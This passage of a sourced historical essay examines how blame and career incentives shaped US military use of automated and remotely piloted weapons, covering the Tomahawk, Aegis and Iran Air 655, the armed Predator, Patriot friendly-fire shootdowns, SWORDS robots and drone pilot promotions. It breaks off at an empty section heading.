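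On this view, the innovator risks a career, a reputation and a place in the group, whether or not the idea works. Drake and McClain cite RAND research that found American military personnel systems discourage risk-taking in both career choices and professional performance. They also cite Stephen Gerras and Leonard Wong, who reported that the most successful officers score lower in openness than the general population. If so, promotion boards may produce cautious leaders without punishing anybody, by choosing people who resemble those already at the top.

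They recommend cutting unnecessary rules, crediting adaptability in evaluations, rewarding useful ideas from any rank and setting up units whose job is to experiment. One of their examples is Task Force 59, a Navy unit in the Middle East that works uncrewed craft and artificial intelligence into operations alongside crewed ships. They expect such units to fade when a new commander has other priorities.

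The deviance argument fits Sims, who insulted his superiors, sent his reports around the fleet and wrote to the president, but it is a poor fit for Moffett, a senior insider who worked through a bureau and an act of Congress. If every change counts as deviance, the idea cannot explain why a force resists some changes and accepts others.

The argument suggests another possible reason for something narrower, that blame falls more heavily on the user of a new machine than on the user of an old method. An officer who follows the usual practice shares responsibility for failure with everyone else who follows it, whereas an officer who departs from it has made a personal choice that others can question. Drake and McClain do not test this, and they rely mainly on historical examples and other people's research.

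### How well the theories fit, and which cases are missing

Rosen explains missing rewards better than he explains fear of error, since a new promotion pathway does not reassure a commander outside the new field. The submarine force did not need a new pathway in 1942, because its captains were already submariners with submarines to command. The Navy changed the force's tactics largely by replacing captains and changing what captains had to fear. Both changes happened together, so one cannot tell from the records how much seeing others dismissed emboldened the captains who remained.

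Of the three cases, only the submarine case has documented evidence that the threat of personal punishment discouraged officers from using a weapon boldly, though safety rules, faulty doctrine and bad torpedoes also contributed. The gunnery case is mainly about status and professional pride, and the carrier case is about careers.

The well-known cases are also a skewed sample. Grissom found that scholars in the field study only reforms that improved performance, which is Kuo's main complaint. Rosen said he had searched extensively for clear cases of bad innovation in the American armed forces and found none. Continuous-aim firing, carriers and aggressive submarine tactics all succeeded, so their doubters now look foolish or selfish. The standard examples include no officer whose fear of blame kept a useless device off a ship, and they leave out changes that met less resistance. By Morison's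 account, the US Navy adopted steam turbines, electric motors, explosive shells and hardened armour in the forty years after the Civil War, grudgingly but without needing a president to intervene each time.

Grant (2020), in *Military Innovation in the Third Age of U.S. Unmanned Aviation, 1991–2015*, avoids part of this problem by including failures. He examined ten Air Force and Navy drone programmes, from simple aircraft to advanced combat prototypes, some adopted and some rejected. No single theory explained the pattern. The services tended to adopt a drone when it solved a definite military problem and had steady funding, while beliefs and culture strengthened or weakened the case for it. Grant also concluded that civilian leaders no longer have the influence over the services that Posen's theory requires.

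Grant's findings count against any claim that career incentives or blame alone decide what armed forces buy. They are weaker evidence about fear of blame in the field, because he studied whole programmes and most of the drones the services adopted were remotely piloted.

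## Automatic weapons and the armed Predator, 1980s to 2001

By the 1980s the US Navy had an anti-ship Tomahawk cruise missile that searched for ships the firing crew could not see, and the Aegis air-defence system, which could fire at incoming missiles without waiting for an order. In 2001 the Air Force finished arming the Predator, a remotely piloted drone that fired only on a person's command. The Predator was the least autonomous of the three, but officials argued for months about who should have the authority to fire it.

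### A missile that searched for its own target

Naval Gazing's *Tomahawk Part 2* (2020), an article from a naval history blog, describes the US Navy's effort to hit Soviet warships from about 250 nautical miles away, which was difficult because the targets were far beyond the firing ship's horizon. The Soviet navy used aircraft to watch the target and send corrections to its missiles in flight, but American submarines depended on stealth, which ruled that method out. The US Navy instead combined reports from satellites, patrol aircraft and radio direction-finders, and used computers to estimate how far each ship had moved since its last sighting. The results usually reached the firing ship in less than an hour.

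The crew then planned a route that gave the missile the best chance of meeting its target and avoiding merchant ships. According to the technical reference page *Raytheon (General Dynamics) AGM/BGM/RGM/UGM-109 Tomahawk*, the missile flew towards the target's expected position and began a winding search short of it. It searched for enemy radar signals and scanned with its own radar until it locked on to a ship, and the crew could not correct it after launch.

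The Tomahawk had to find a moving ship on its own. At the missile's top speed, which Army Recognition gives as about 570 miles per hour, a flight of 250 nautical miles takes half an hour. A warship moving at 30 knots covers 15 nautical miles in that time, and 30 more if the sighting was already an hour old at launch. If the ship had changed course, it could be anywhere within 45 nautical miles of its last known position, an area of more than 6,000 square nautical miles.

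Naval Gazing reports that in one simulation in the 1980s, the Navy fired 139 of these missiles. Seventeen of them, or 12%, hit the intended target, while the Navy's goal had been 90%. Another 53 hit other enemy ships and eight hit neutral ships, so 61 of the 78 missiles that hit anything hit a ship that no person had selected.

In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) measures a weapon's "damage potential" by how much harm it could do before a person could correct it, which depends partly on how long and how widely it can search. A typical American anti-radar missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a known or likely target, while Israel's Harpy can search for more than two and a half hours. The anti-ship Tomahawk fell between them. Each Tomahawk could hit only one wrong ship. A captain who learned of a mistake could stop firing but could not correct the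 missiles already in the air.

Complaints about the anti-ship Tomahawk's accuracy are better documented than its reputation as an autonomous weapon that commanders were reluctant to use. Naval Gazing traces those complaints to results like those in the simulation. A captain had an obvious personal reason to hesitate, since roughly one missile in 17 hit a neutral ship in the simulation and investigators would have known who ordered the launch. But a captain with no career to protect might also have hesitated to spend an expensive missile on a 12% chance of hitting the right ship. Captains never had to make that choice against the Soviet navy, because the Cold War ended without the fleet battle the Navy had built the weapon for.

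The Navy withdrew the anti-ship Tomahawk in 1994 and converted the missiles to attack targets on land, according to Seaforces Online's *RGM-109 Tomahawk UGM TLAM*. The end of the threat from the Soviet fleet, which the missile was meant to sink, explains the timing better than reluctance does, since the Navy had kept the missile throughout the 1980s despite its inaccuracy. The land-attack version had also proved itself in the 1991 Gulf War. Doubts about the anti-ship missile probably made it easier to give up.

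The Navy has since brought the anti-ship role back. NAVAIR, which develops naval aircraft and missiles, describes the Maritime Strike Tomahawk as part of a family of missiles that can receive new target information in flight. Army Recognition reported in 2026 that the destroyer USS *Spruance* had fired one in combat. The role's return fits both explanations, because the Navy again has rival fleets to worry about and crews no longer have to rely on the missile for the whole search.

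### Aegis and Iran Air 655

Aegis connects a warship's radar, computers and missiles so that the crew can deal with many aircraft and missiles at once. The crew decides how much to leave to the computer. In the manual and semi-automatic modes, Aegis tracks contacts and helps to prepare a shot, but a person must order it. Aegis is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon only in its most automatic mode, which is meant for attacks too fast or too large for people to manage. In that mode, it fires at any contact that meets rules the crew set in advance, unless someone intervenes.

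On 3 July 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655, a scheduled Airbus flight, approached. The crew mistook it for an Iranian F-14 fighter. Two missiles, launched on Captain Will Rogers's order rather than automatically, destroyed the airliner and killed all 290 people aboard.

Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* describes how a correct computer reading misled Rogers. The *Vincennes* and the frigate USS *Sides* were tracking the airliner under different numbers, 4474 and 4131. Aegis combined the two tracks under 4131, then reassigned 4474 to a US Navy jet elsewhere over the Gulf. When Rogers asked what 4474 was doing, his crew answered that it was descending at 450 knots. This was true of the Navy jet, but the airliner was climbing at about 360 knots.

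The captain of the *Sides* had noticed that the aircraft was climbing and emitting no F-14 radar signals, and had concluded that it was civilian. He didn't tell the *Vincennes*, because he assumed that Aegis gave its crew better information than he had. His confidence in Aegis removed a human check, even though a human still controlled the missiles.

Time reported in 1988 that Navy leaders had feared Aegis would be blamed, but the leaked findings of Rear Admiral William Fogarty's inquiry blamed the crew for misreading the data under pressure. The Bureau of Ordnance had similarly blamed submarine captains for its faulty torpedoes, whereas Aegis had tracked the airliner correctly. Still, a design that gives an old track number to a different aircraft during an engagement makes such a misreading more likely.

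The Pentagon then cleared Rogers and his crew. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*, Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said Rogers had never received the clear evidence he thought he needed that the aircraft was not hostile. The inquiry faulted one officer, Commander Lustig, for failing to check the information he passed to the captain. But in a memorandum published with the Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), the defence secretary directed that an administrative censure be withdrawn. The recipient, whose name is redacted in the published copy, was presumably Lustig.

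Rogers kept command of the *Vincennes* until 1989, received the Legion of Merit for his time as its captain and retired in 1991 without becoming an admiral. It is impossible to tell whether the shootdown kept him from being promoted, since most Navy captains never become admirals.

The leniency toward Rogers shows that a disastrous error with a new machine does not always end an officer's career. By contrast, the captain of the USS *Fitzgerald* lost his command for a collision that happened while he was in bed. One likely reason for the difference is that Rogers was in combat and believed he was defending his ship. Another is that a year earlier, in the same waters, an Iraqi aircraft had hit the frigate USS *Stark* with two missiles and killed 37 sailors. The Navy relieved the *Stark*'s captain, who had not defended his ship in time. It thus punished his error of omission more than Rogers's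 error of commission, whereas superiors usually do the opposite.

A captain in the Gulf in 1988 therefore had some reason to think firing was safer for his career than waiting. That could have encouraged captains to use automatic defences, though there is no evidence that it did. Neither case shows how the Navy would have treated a captain who left Aegis in its most automatic mode and let it shoot down an airliner.

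### Arming a remotely piloted aircraft

The Predator was a drone that a pilot flew over a radio or satellite link, while a second crew member operated its cameras and, later, its targeting laser. The crew launched each missile and guided it with the laser. Because the aircraft did not select targets, its history is weak evidence about whether officers trust a machine's judgement. It is better evidence about how organisations behave when nobody has settled who may use a new weapon or who pays if it is lost.

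Air & Space Magazine's *Hellfire Meets Predator* describes a 1971 Air Force test in which a drone launched a missile at a ground target, but the service lost interest after the Vietnam War. A retired general told Woods (2015), in *The Story of America's Very First Drone Strike*, that many at the Pentagon and the CIA later strongly opposed arming any surveillance aircraft. The reason the general gave, that weapons would distract crews from finding targets, concerns the mission rather than blame.

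The Kosovo war of 1999 changed some minds. Controllers at the allied air operations centre in Italy could see Serbian vehicles on the Predator's video, but found it nearly impossible to guide strike pilots to them by voice. The Air Force gave Big Safari, an office that modifies aircraft outside the normal purchasing process, three weeks to add a laser that could mark targets for other aircraft. *Predator's Big Safari* (Whittle, 2011) recounts that the first full test went well until the drone landed. Its front landing gear then collapsed and the laser turret hit the runway, which delayed the project by eight days.

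Air Combat Command, which provided the Air Force's Predator crews, would not take responsibility for operating the two modified drones. Big Safari kept them on its own books, accepted financial liability for them and borrowed crews. On 2 June one of the drones marked a building where a Serbian vehicle was hidden, and an A-10 attack aircraft bombed it. Moving the liability to another office had allowed an experimental system to be used in the war. But the dispute was between organisations and does not show that any officer feared for his own career or pay.

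When the drones returned, Air Combat Command removed the lasers because they were not an official requirement. General John Jumper, who had suggested the laser while commanding American air forces in Europe and now headed Air Combat Command, was furious. On 1 May 2000 he announced that the Air Force would arm the Predator. According to the National Security Archive's *Predator* (2014), a collection of declassified and other documents, he wanted to hit targets that moved before a bomber could arrive, and his decision had nothing to do with the CIA or al-Qaeda.

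Officers offered Jumper three weapons, including a small cruise missile called the Low Cost Autonomous Attack System. They considered it technically risky and did not expect production before 2007. Jumper rejected this more autonomous weapon because it was unfinished and chose the Hellfire, a laser-guided anti-tank missile that the Army already owned in the thousands.

Congress had to approve arming the Predator as a new programme, and Air Force lawyers stopped physical work for ten days until it did. State Department lawyers also thought an armed Predator might count as a ground-launched cruise missile, which a 1987 treaty with the Soviet Union banned. Until there was a ruling, engineers were not allowed to attach a missile to a complete aircraft, so they took off the wings, propped them on sawhorses and wired up the launcher there. In December 2000 the Pentagon decided the treaty did not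 apply. Richard Clarke, the White House counterterrorism coordinator, had pointed out that a cruise missile carries its own warhead, whereas a Predator was an aircraft that came back and landed.

The tests then moved quickly. On 23 January 2001 the team chained a Predator to a concrete pad on a small mountain in California and fired an unarmed Hellfire into a tank three miles away. On 16 February the Predator launched one in flight, and on 21 February it fired a live missile. By the end of May the team had launched missiles from as high as 15,000 feet.

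Killing a person with a Hellfire missile was harder than hitting a tank. The CIA paid for a replica of a mud-brick building from one of Osama bin Laden's compounds, and the Air Force fired Hellfires into it. The missiles punched through the wall and buried themselves in the ground, so anyone inside would probably have survived unless they were very close to the explosion.

### The argument over who would fire

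The CIA wanted the Predator to find bin Laden, the leader of al-Qaeda. In September 2000 an Air Force crew began flying unarmed Predators over Afghanistan for the agency. The 9/11 Commission reports that ten of the 15 trial missions succeeded and that analysts thought two had probably filmed bin Laden. The second time, Whittle writes, no submarine was in position to launch cruise missiles. An armed drone could have fired without waiting for one.

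Clarke wanted to resume the flights in 2001. Cofer Black, the head of the CIA's Counterterrorist Center, preferred to wait for the armed version. Afghan fighter aircraft had already tried to intercept a Predator, and he warned that the Taliban, who then ruled most of Afghanistan, might parade "a charred Predator in front of CNN" and that this could end the programme. Officers on the Joint Staff shared his concern, and the White House went along with them.

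The unarmed Predator had already done this job, so immature technology cannot explain that delay. Officials held it back partly because they feared a visible failure, though their stated concern was for the programme rather than for anyone's career. Waiting also had a tactical purpose, since another sighting would be more useful if the drone could fire.

The armed version caused further disputes. A Predator cost about $3 million, and the CIA and the Pentagon each thought the other should pay if one crashed on a CIA mission. George Tenet, the CIA's director, also questioned whether the agency should operate an armed aircraft. According to the 9/11 Commission, he asked what the chain of command would be, who would take the shot, and whether the country's leaders were comfortable with the CIA acting outside normal military command. When two senior CIA officials said either of them would happily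 pull the trigger, Tenet was appalled and told them neither they nor he had the authority to do so.

These objections were partly about accountability, but they are weak evidence of career fears. Tenet was a political appointee who faced no promotion board, and a CIA director had good reason to ask for clear authority before his agency killed someone. His two colleagues worked for the same agency under the same laws and were ready to fire. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that many officials in both the Clinton and Bush administrations had broader doubts about where such a cheap, low-risk way of killing might lead.

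In July 2001 Stephen Hadley, the deputy national security adviser, told the CIA and the Pentagon to have armed Predators ready by 1 September and to agree on costs by 1 August, but they did not agree. On 1 August a committee of deputy heads of departments concluded that the CIA could lawfully use the Predator to kill bin Laden or one of his deputies, because this would be self-defence, not assassination. The committee left more senior officials to decide who would pay, who would authorise a strike and who would fire.

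Those officials met on 4 September. Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, had heard from her staff that the armed Predator was not ready, and she talked about using it in the spring of 2002. The group agreed that the country needed the weapon but did not decide who would control it. Tenet, who had been reluctant about reconnaissance flights as well, agreed to resume them.

The 9/11 Commission concluded that these debates had "little impact" on when the aircraft was ready for combat, because officers and engineers were still working on the missile. Jumper told the commission he would be shocked if any modern programme had moved faster. This is strong evidence against the view that CIA caution alone kept a finished weapon on the ground.

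### What the attacks changed

Within hours of the attacks on 11 September, the head of Big Safari told his team to pack. Three days later they were in Uzbekistan with three armed Predators. Officials had called the system unready on 4 September. Engineers could not have solved its main problems in ten days, but the attacks had lowered the standard the aircraft needed to meet.

Much of the preparation had begun months before the attacks, as the table shows, so the deployment was not a sudden reversal. According to the National Security Archive, members of the Air Force unit that had filmed bin Laden were already gathering at CIA headquarters on the morning of the attacks.

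| | Before 11 September 2001 | After the attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Missile tests | The Air Force had fired Hellfires from 15,000 feet and was trying to make them deadlier to people | Crews took the aircraft to war with this work unfinished |
| Money | Jumper had obtained $3 million in 2000, and the Air Force moved another $2.275 million to the project in July 2001 | The argument over who would pay for a lost aircraft no longer held up deployment |
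| Legal authority | Officials had agreed that the CIA could kill bin Laden or his deputies | Congress authorised military force, and Taliban leaders became targets too |
| Cost of not acting | Officials were weighing a possible future attack | Nearly 3,000 people had died |
| Authority to fire | Unsettled | Still unclear on the first night of the war |

The largest change after the attacks was that officials risked more blame for not acting. Before the attacks, a crashed drone or a mistaken strike would have embarrassed whoever had approved it, while few people would have noticed a decision to wait. Afterwards, everyone involved knew that another missed chance to kill bin Laden could be the subject of an inquiry. Tenet became an enthusiast for the Predator. His change of mind can reasonably be explained using the decision model set out earlier, as a response to superiors assigning more blame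 for inaction, but patriotism, grief and a clear order from the president would have pushed him the same way.

### The first night of the war

On 7 October 2001 a Predator followed a convoy that American officials believed was carrying Mullah Omar, the Taliban's leader. An Air Force captain and a sergeant controlled the drone from the CIA's grounds in Virginia. *How We Missed Mullah Omar* (Whittle 2014) reconstructs the confusion that followed. General Tommy Franks, who commanded the war, was watching the video in Florida. Lieutenant General Charles Wald, who ran the air campaign from Saudi Arabia, could not see it live because the screen had been put in a smaller building next door to hide the drone from French and Saudi officers.

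The Americans had already decided not to bomb Omar's home for fear of killing civilians. When the convoy stopped at another compound in Kandahar, Franks kept the decision to bomb it for himself. Wald's deputy, David Deptula, thought the choice belonged to Wald. Wald was less surprised, because he knew the president and the defence secretary worried that civilian deaths could turn Afghans and other Muslims against the United States and affect the outcome of the war.

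Then a voice that nobody in Wald's command post recognised said, "Cleared to fire." Wald assumed someone was directing fighter aircraft and ordered them to stop, but the clearance was for the Predator. Its missile destroyed a vehicle outside the compound and killed several people, probably bodyguards. Omar escaped. Deptula told Woods that aircraft with 1,000-pound bombs had been two minutes away and could have destroyed the building. Wald was so angry that he threatened to call off the night's bombing.

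Accounts still disagree about who gave the order. Whittle's 2011 history attributes it to Franks. Woods found that even the generals involved were unsure, and Deptula admitted to him that in the rush to war nobody had paid much attention to who was in charge of the drone. A week after the strike, *The Independent* relayed a *New Yorker* report that Omar had escaped because no one controlling the Predator had the authority to fire, but later histories show that the crew did fire. The same report described Defence Secretary Donald Rumsfeld as enraged by the missed opportunity, which suggests that commanders might already have to answer for failing to kill a target.

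These early mistakes did not slow the Predator's adoption. According to a former CIA officer whose memoir Woods cites, a CIA drone nearly attacked the agency's own team on 12 October after analysts mistook the team for al-Qaeda. By mid-November the CIA's drones had reportedly fired about 40 Hellfires. In December President George W. Bush told military cadets that the Predator had faced sceptics before the war because "it did not fit the old ways", and that the armed forces now had too few uncrewed vehicles.

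## Robots and drones in Iraq and Afghanistan, 2003 to 2014, and their aftermath

During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, the Army made heavy use of Patriot, a truck-mounted system of radar, computers and missiles that could select a target and fire at it without an order from its crew. It was far more autonomous than the Predator. Over the next decade American forces also sent armed ground robots to Iraq, built up a force of more than 1,300 drone pilots and paired drones with attack helicopters. People steered the robots and drones remotely, so of these systems only Patriot shows how soldiers and their superiors treated a weapon that could fire by itself.

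### Patriot's automatic mode

In semi-automatic mode, Patriot's computer helps the crew track and identify an object, but does not fire until an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, which makes Patriot an operator-supervised autonomous weapon in the Pentagon's terms.

John Hawley, a psychologist who began studying Patriot for the Army in the late 1970s, thinks the automatic mode was wrong for the system from the start. In *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), he traces its firing logic to Safeguard, an American system of the early 1970s for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. In a nuclear war, Safeguard's users would have accepted a very high risk of error. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft also fly and the computer is much more likely to mistake one object for another.

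When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War because Iraq's Scud ballistic missiles arrived too fast for people to manage every step of an engagement. Patriot reportedly had near misses with friendly aircraft but hit none, and the Army came home confident in the automatic mode. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper on the dangers of relying on it and made the same case to the people who developed Patriot and its training, but they did not take his advice. The Army then shortened crews' training and staffed the system with less experienced soldiers.

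### The Tornado and the F/A-18

Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado jet was descending towards its base in Kuwait. Its flight path happened to match a Patriot battery's computer criteria for an anti-radar missile. The battery sent a coded radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but the Tornado did not reply, probably because its transponder had lost power without setting off a warning in the cockpit. The Patriot crew saw a missile coming straight at them on their screen and fired, killing the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

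The British inquiry, summarised in *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (Ministry of Defence, 2004), found that the Patriot crew had followed their rules of engagement. The computer's criteria for identifying anti-radar missiles were very broad, because they covered missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq was known to have. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider picture of the airspace. They also lacked the codes for a second identification signal that all coalition aircraft used. The inquiry thought the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because the aircraft's flight path was changing. It estimated that the crew had about a minute to decide, whereas *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) puts the time at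 less than ten seconds.

Commanders then wanted a second check before any launch. They left batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The tactical director, an officer in the battalion's command post, ordered batteries to bring their launchers to ready. According to Hawley, the director only meant to prepare, and had either forgotten or never known that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first launcher that became ready fired a missile. The missile switched on its own seeker near its supposed target, found a US Navy F/A-18, and killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

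US Central Command, which ran the war, described the second shootdown differently. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), it concluded that two batteries and the command post had each mistaken White's aircraft for a missile. In its account, their agreement made all of them more confident, and an officer at the command post ordered the launch of two missiles, killing White. Hawley's account is that nobody intended to fire, and that a precaution meant to restore human control caused the launch because operators had to remember which mode the machine was in.

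The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported that Patriot units engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending and destroyed at least eight. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions in the same period, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. Patriot units shot down friendly aircraft on two of those missions, an error rate of about one in 20,000. Because friendly flights so outnumbered enemy missiles, even this low error rate meant that two of the 11 engagements by American Patriot units, or 18%, were against friendly aircraft.

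### Who answered for the deaths

The inquiries mostly faulted how the Army had prepared its crews. Tests before the war had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the developers had not fully fixed the problem, and crews' training did not cover it. According to Hawley, soldiers instead learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system "without question". The Army's board of inquiry criticised the training as "rote drills" and thought Patriot too lethal for crews trained to such a low standard. In a July 2003 briefing, quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army admitted that officers had spent 12 years concentrating on ballistic missiles and had lost some of the skills needed to keep track of aircraft.

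Hardly anyone faced punishment. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports Central Command's finding that the crew who shot down the Tornado had not been negligent, and its statement that no one had been charged or disciplined. A British minister told Parliament that the loss had several causes rather than a single one (Hansard, 2004). After the second shootdown, the Army's board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director, saying he could have aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unfair because the board was judging him with hindsight and the crews had done what the Army taught them. Central Command announced in December 2004 that no disciplinary action was warranted, which suggests that the tactical director was never reprimanded.

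Patriot crews had little career reason to distrust the automatic mode, and in their case the accountability rules encouraged soldiers to use an autonomous weapon too readily. An operator who overrode a correct warning might have let a missile kill soldiers, while one who followed the computer was following training and procedure, which investigators accepted as a defence. Major General Michael Vane, who asked Hawley's laboratory to study the shootdowns, described the operators' work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic" and worried about their "absolute trust in automation".

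After the second shootdown the Air Force, which had operational control of Patriot units, forbade them to fire without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. A ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for a battery to ask permission, so in Hawley's view the order effectively took Patriot out of the war. Iraq fired no more missiles at the areas Patriot was defending, so nobody found out what harm the order would have allowed. Similar restrictions were still in force when Hawley wrote in 2017.

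The Air Force's order shows a military organisation cutting back the use of an autonomous weapon because of the weapon's mistakes, but it isn't evidence that any general was protecting a career. Two shootdowns in 11 days, with thousands of friendly aircraft still flying, would have given a commander with no personal stake a good reason to issue the same order.

The Army changed its own practices more slowly. It added more oversight of decisions to fire, taught trainees to question the computer's classifications and tested a larger command post modelled on those of Aegis cruisers. In that 2006 test, crews working with new software still made errors like those of 2003. Hawley also noticed that the Army's earlier studies of how people worked with Patriot never mentioned the cruiser USS *Vincennes*, whose crew had misread a similar system 15 years before the Iraq war.

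### Armed robots behind sandbags

SWORDS was a small tracked robot with a light machine gun. A soldier drove and fired it from a control terminal, and it did not select targets, so it was no more autonomous than a Predator. The Army first planned to send 18 to Iraq in the spring of 2005, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Army's Latest Recruits for Iraq*. Three arrived in 2007. Supporters expected the robots to go around corners and into buildings ahead of soldiers, at a time when gunshots were the second-largest cause of battlefield casualties, after improvised bombs.

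Magnuson's *Armed robots sidelined in Iraqi fight* reported in 2008 that the Army's armed robots in Iraq were sitting behind sandbags in fixed positions because senior Army leaders thought it unsafe to send them on combat missions. Robert Quinn, an executive at Foster-Miller, which made the robots, asked why the Army didn't "just put it on a tripod". He described a circular problem in which the Army had no tactics for armed robots and could not develop any until it had enough robots to train with. There is no report that the three robots ever fired in combat.

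Kevin Fahey, the Army official in charge of ground combat programmes, blamed a technical fault. He told a robotics conference in April 2008 that the robot's gun had moved without a command. It had never fired without one, but "everybody lost confidence in it". The Army had developed SWORDS under an urgent request, without the usual thorough engineering. Fahey also warned that one serious accident could keep armed robots out of service for "about 10 to 20 years".

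News outlets turned Fahey's remarks into a story about robots rebelling against soldiers. The Register's *US war robots in Iraq 'turned guns' on fleshy comrades* (2008) reported that the machines had tried to aim at soldiers and that the Army had withdrawn them. Fahey then told another outlet that SWORDS was still deployed, according to Engadget's *Armed robots not pulled from Iraq after all*. *Popular Mechanics*, which had published the original story, complained that others had used it to start a false rumour, in a passage quoted in Slashdot's *The Inside Story of the Armed Robot Pullout Rumor*. The magazine added that neither Foster-Miller nor its parent company had explained what the technical problems were.

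The correction concerned the withdrawal and the supposed attack on soldiers. A robot did move in some way without a command, although accounts differ on the details. Fahey said the turret moved. Magnuson wrote in *Unpacking the idea of armed ground robots*, almost a decade after the deployment, that the whole robot moved by itself during a demonstration for Army leaders shortly before it went to Iraq. The commander in Iraq then ordered his troops to use the robots only as fixed guns.

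Fahey's warning shows that officials feared a visible failure, but he was afraid for the technology's future, as Cofer Black of the CIA had been for the Predator's, and did not mention anyone's career. Blame is more likely to have influenced the commander in Iraq, who would have had to answer for a robot that shot the wrong person. However, no published account gives his reasons, and the danger of a machine gun that moves without a command is enough on its own to explain his order.

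A lack of money also held the programme back. The Army had approved 80 more robots, but a spokesman quoted in *Rifle Robots Rigged and Ready* (2007) said they were on hold because of limited funds, and the responsible office did not ask for more. *Gun-toting robots*, another magazine article of the period, noted a further weakness in the design, which was that a child with a baseball bat could defeat a robot that could not move.

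The Army never built the 80 robots, and almost ten years after SWORDS reached Iraq, American forces still had no armed ground robots in their inventory. Fahey had feared that an accident would cause a long delay, but the delay happened without one. Unreliable technology may not be the whole explanation, since a successor called MAARS worked as intended at a demonstration in 2010. Military robots of that generation often failed, however. *The Drone Revolution Revisited* (2016), from the Center for the Study of the Drone, followed up on 30 robotic systems from a 2009 survey and found that 14 were cancelled or inactive.

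### Drone pilots and the Air Force

The Predator and its larger successor, the Reaper, worked, and commanders wanted more of them than the Air Force could supply. In April 2008 Defense Secretary Robert Gates told officers at the Air Force's war college that getting more surveillance aircraft to the wars had been "like pulling teeth" because people were stuck in old ways of doing business. In June he removed the Air Force's top civilian and top general.

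The official reason for dismissing the Air Force's leaders was the service's poor handling of nuclear weapons, after serious lapses in 2006 and 2007. Grant writes that exasperated civilians fired the leaders and that the service then expanded its drone fleet, which makes the dismissals look like punishment for failing to adopt drones. Such punishment would give others a powerful reason to adopt them. Despite the official reason, officers could have taken the dismissals as a warning about drones, given what Gates had said two months earlier. The Air Force also had only about 400 drone pilots in 2008, which limited how fast the fleet could grow. Its leaders were partly responsible for that shortage because they decided how many pilots to train.

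Until 2010 the Air Force took all its drone pilots from crewed aircraft. A fighter pilot ordered to fly Predators might expect to go back to fighters, and had little reason to become an expert on drones. In 2010 the service created a separate career field for officers who would fly only drones, a promotion pathway of the kind Rosen describes. As of 2014 the Navy still borrowed pilots from crewed aircraft, while the Army and Marine Corps used enlisted soldiers and marines to fly their drones.

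In *Actions Needed to Strengthen Management of Unmanned Aerial System Pilots* (2014), Congress's auditors at the Government Accountability Office compared promotions to major, lieutenant colonel and colonel from 2006 onwards and found low rates for drone pilots. The Air Force could not say why, because it had analysed promotions only for a larger group of officers, never for drone pilots separately. The auditors warned that its efforts to raise the rates might therefore be aimed at the wrong causes.

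Workload may have contributed to drone pilots' low promotion rates. Drone units had too few pilots, and long hours left them little time for the training and development that help an officer advance. The Air Force attributed the low rates to the newness of the field. In Live Science's *US Air Force Facing Drone Pilot Shortage, Study Finds*, a spokeswoman said that new career fields take about 20 years to mature and that promotion rates take time to settle when members come from varied backgrounds. Commanders may also have sent their weaker pilots to drones and kept the best for crewed aircraft, in which case promotion boards might have passed over the same officers in any job.

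GAO's *Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2019) found that drone pilots' promotion rates had improved greatly and had been broadly similar to those of other pilots since 2013. Air Force officials credited the separate career field, which they said had produced more competitive candidates. This implies that earlier candidates were less competitive, which gives some support to the idea that commanders had sent weaker officers.

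The officials' explanation is incomplete. Air Force officers usually come up for promotion to major after about ten years, so a lieutenant who joined the new field in 2010 would have been too junior for nearly all the promotions GAO counted, which ended in 2017. The improvement must have come mostly from older officers who had moved into drones from other work. The secretary of the Air Force had also given promotion boards special instructions meant to raise drone pilots' rates. In 2014 GAO had recommended that the Air Force analyse whether being a drone pilot affects an officer's chances of promotion. As of 2019 this was the only one of GAO's seven recommendations from 2014 that the Air Force had not carried out.

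Drone pilots still had less access to the staff jobs that prepare officers for high rank. In 2018, 83 of these Air Force jobs required a drone pilot and 330 required a fighter pilot. Fighter pilots had more than twice as many of these jobs relative to the number of pilots each field needed. Stars and Stripes' *Promotion rates improving for Air Force drone pilots, GAO says* reported that the gap in promotions was widest at the top. In 2016 boards promoted 20% of eligible drone pilots to colonel, against 63% of fighter pilots and 62% of bomber pilots. So few drone pilots were eligible that one or two promotions would have changed their rate considerably.

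The Air Force expanded its use of drones even though drone pilots had poor promotion prospects. It more than tripled its drone pilots between 2008 and 2013, and by 2013 Predators and Reapers were flying over 300,000 hours a year. It could do this because it could order pilots into the job regardless of the effect on their careers. The lack of rewards probably made the expansion harder and more expensive, since the service struggled to recruit volunteers and ran its units with fewer crews than it considered ideal. These figures do not cover punishment for error, so they are not evidence of whether drone pilots or their commanders feared blame.

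### Apaches and Shadows

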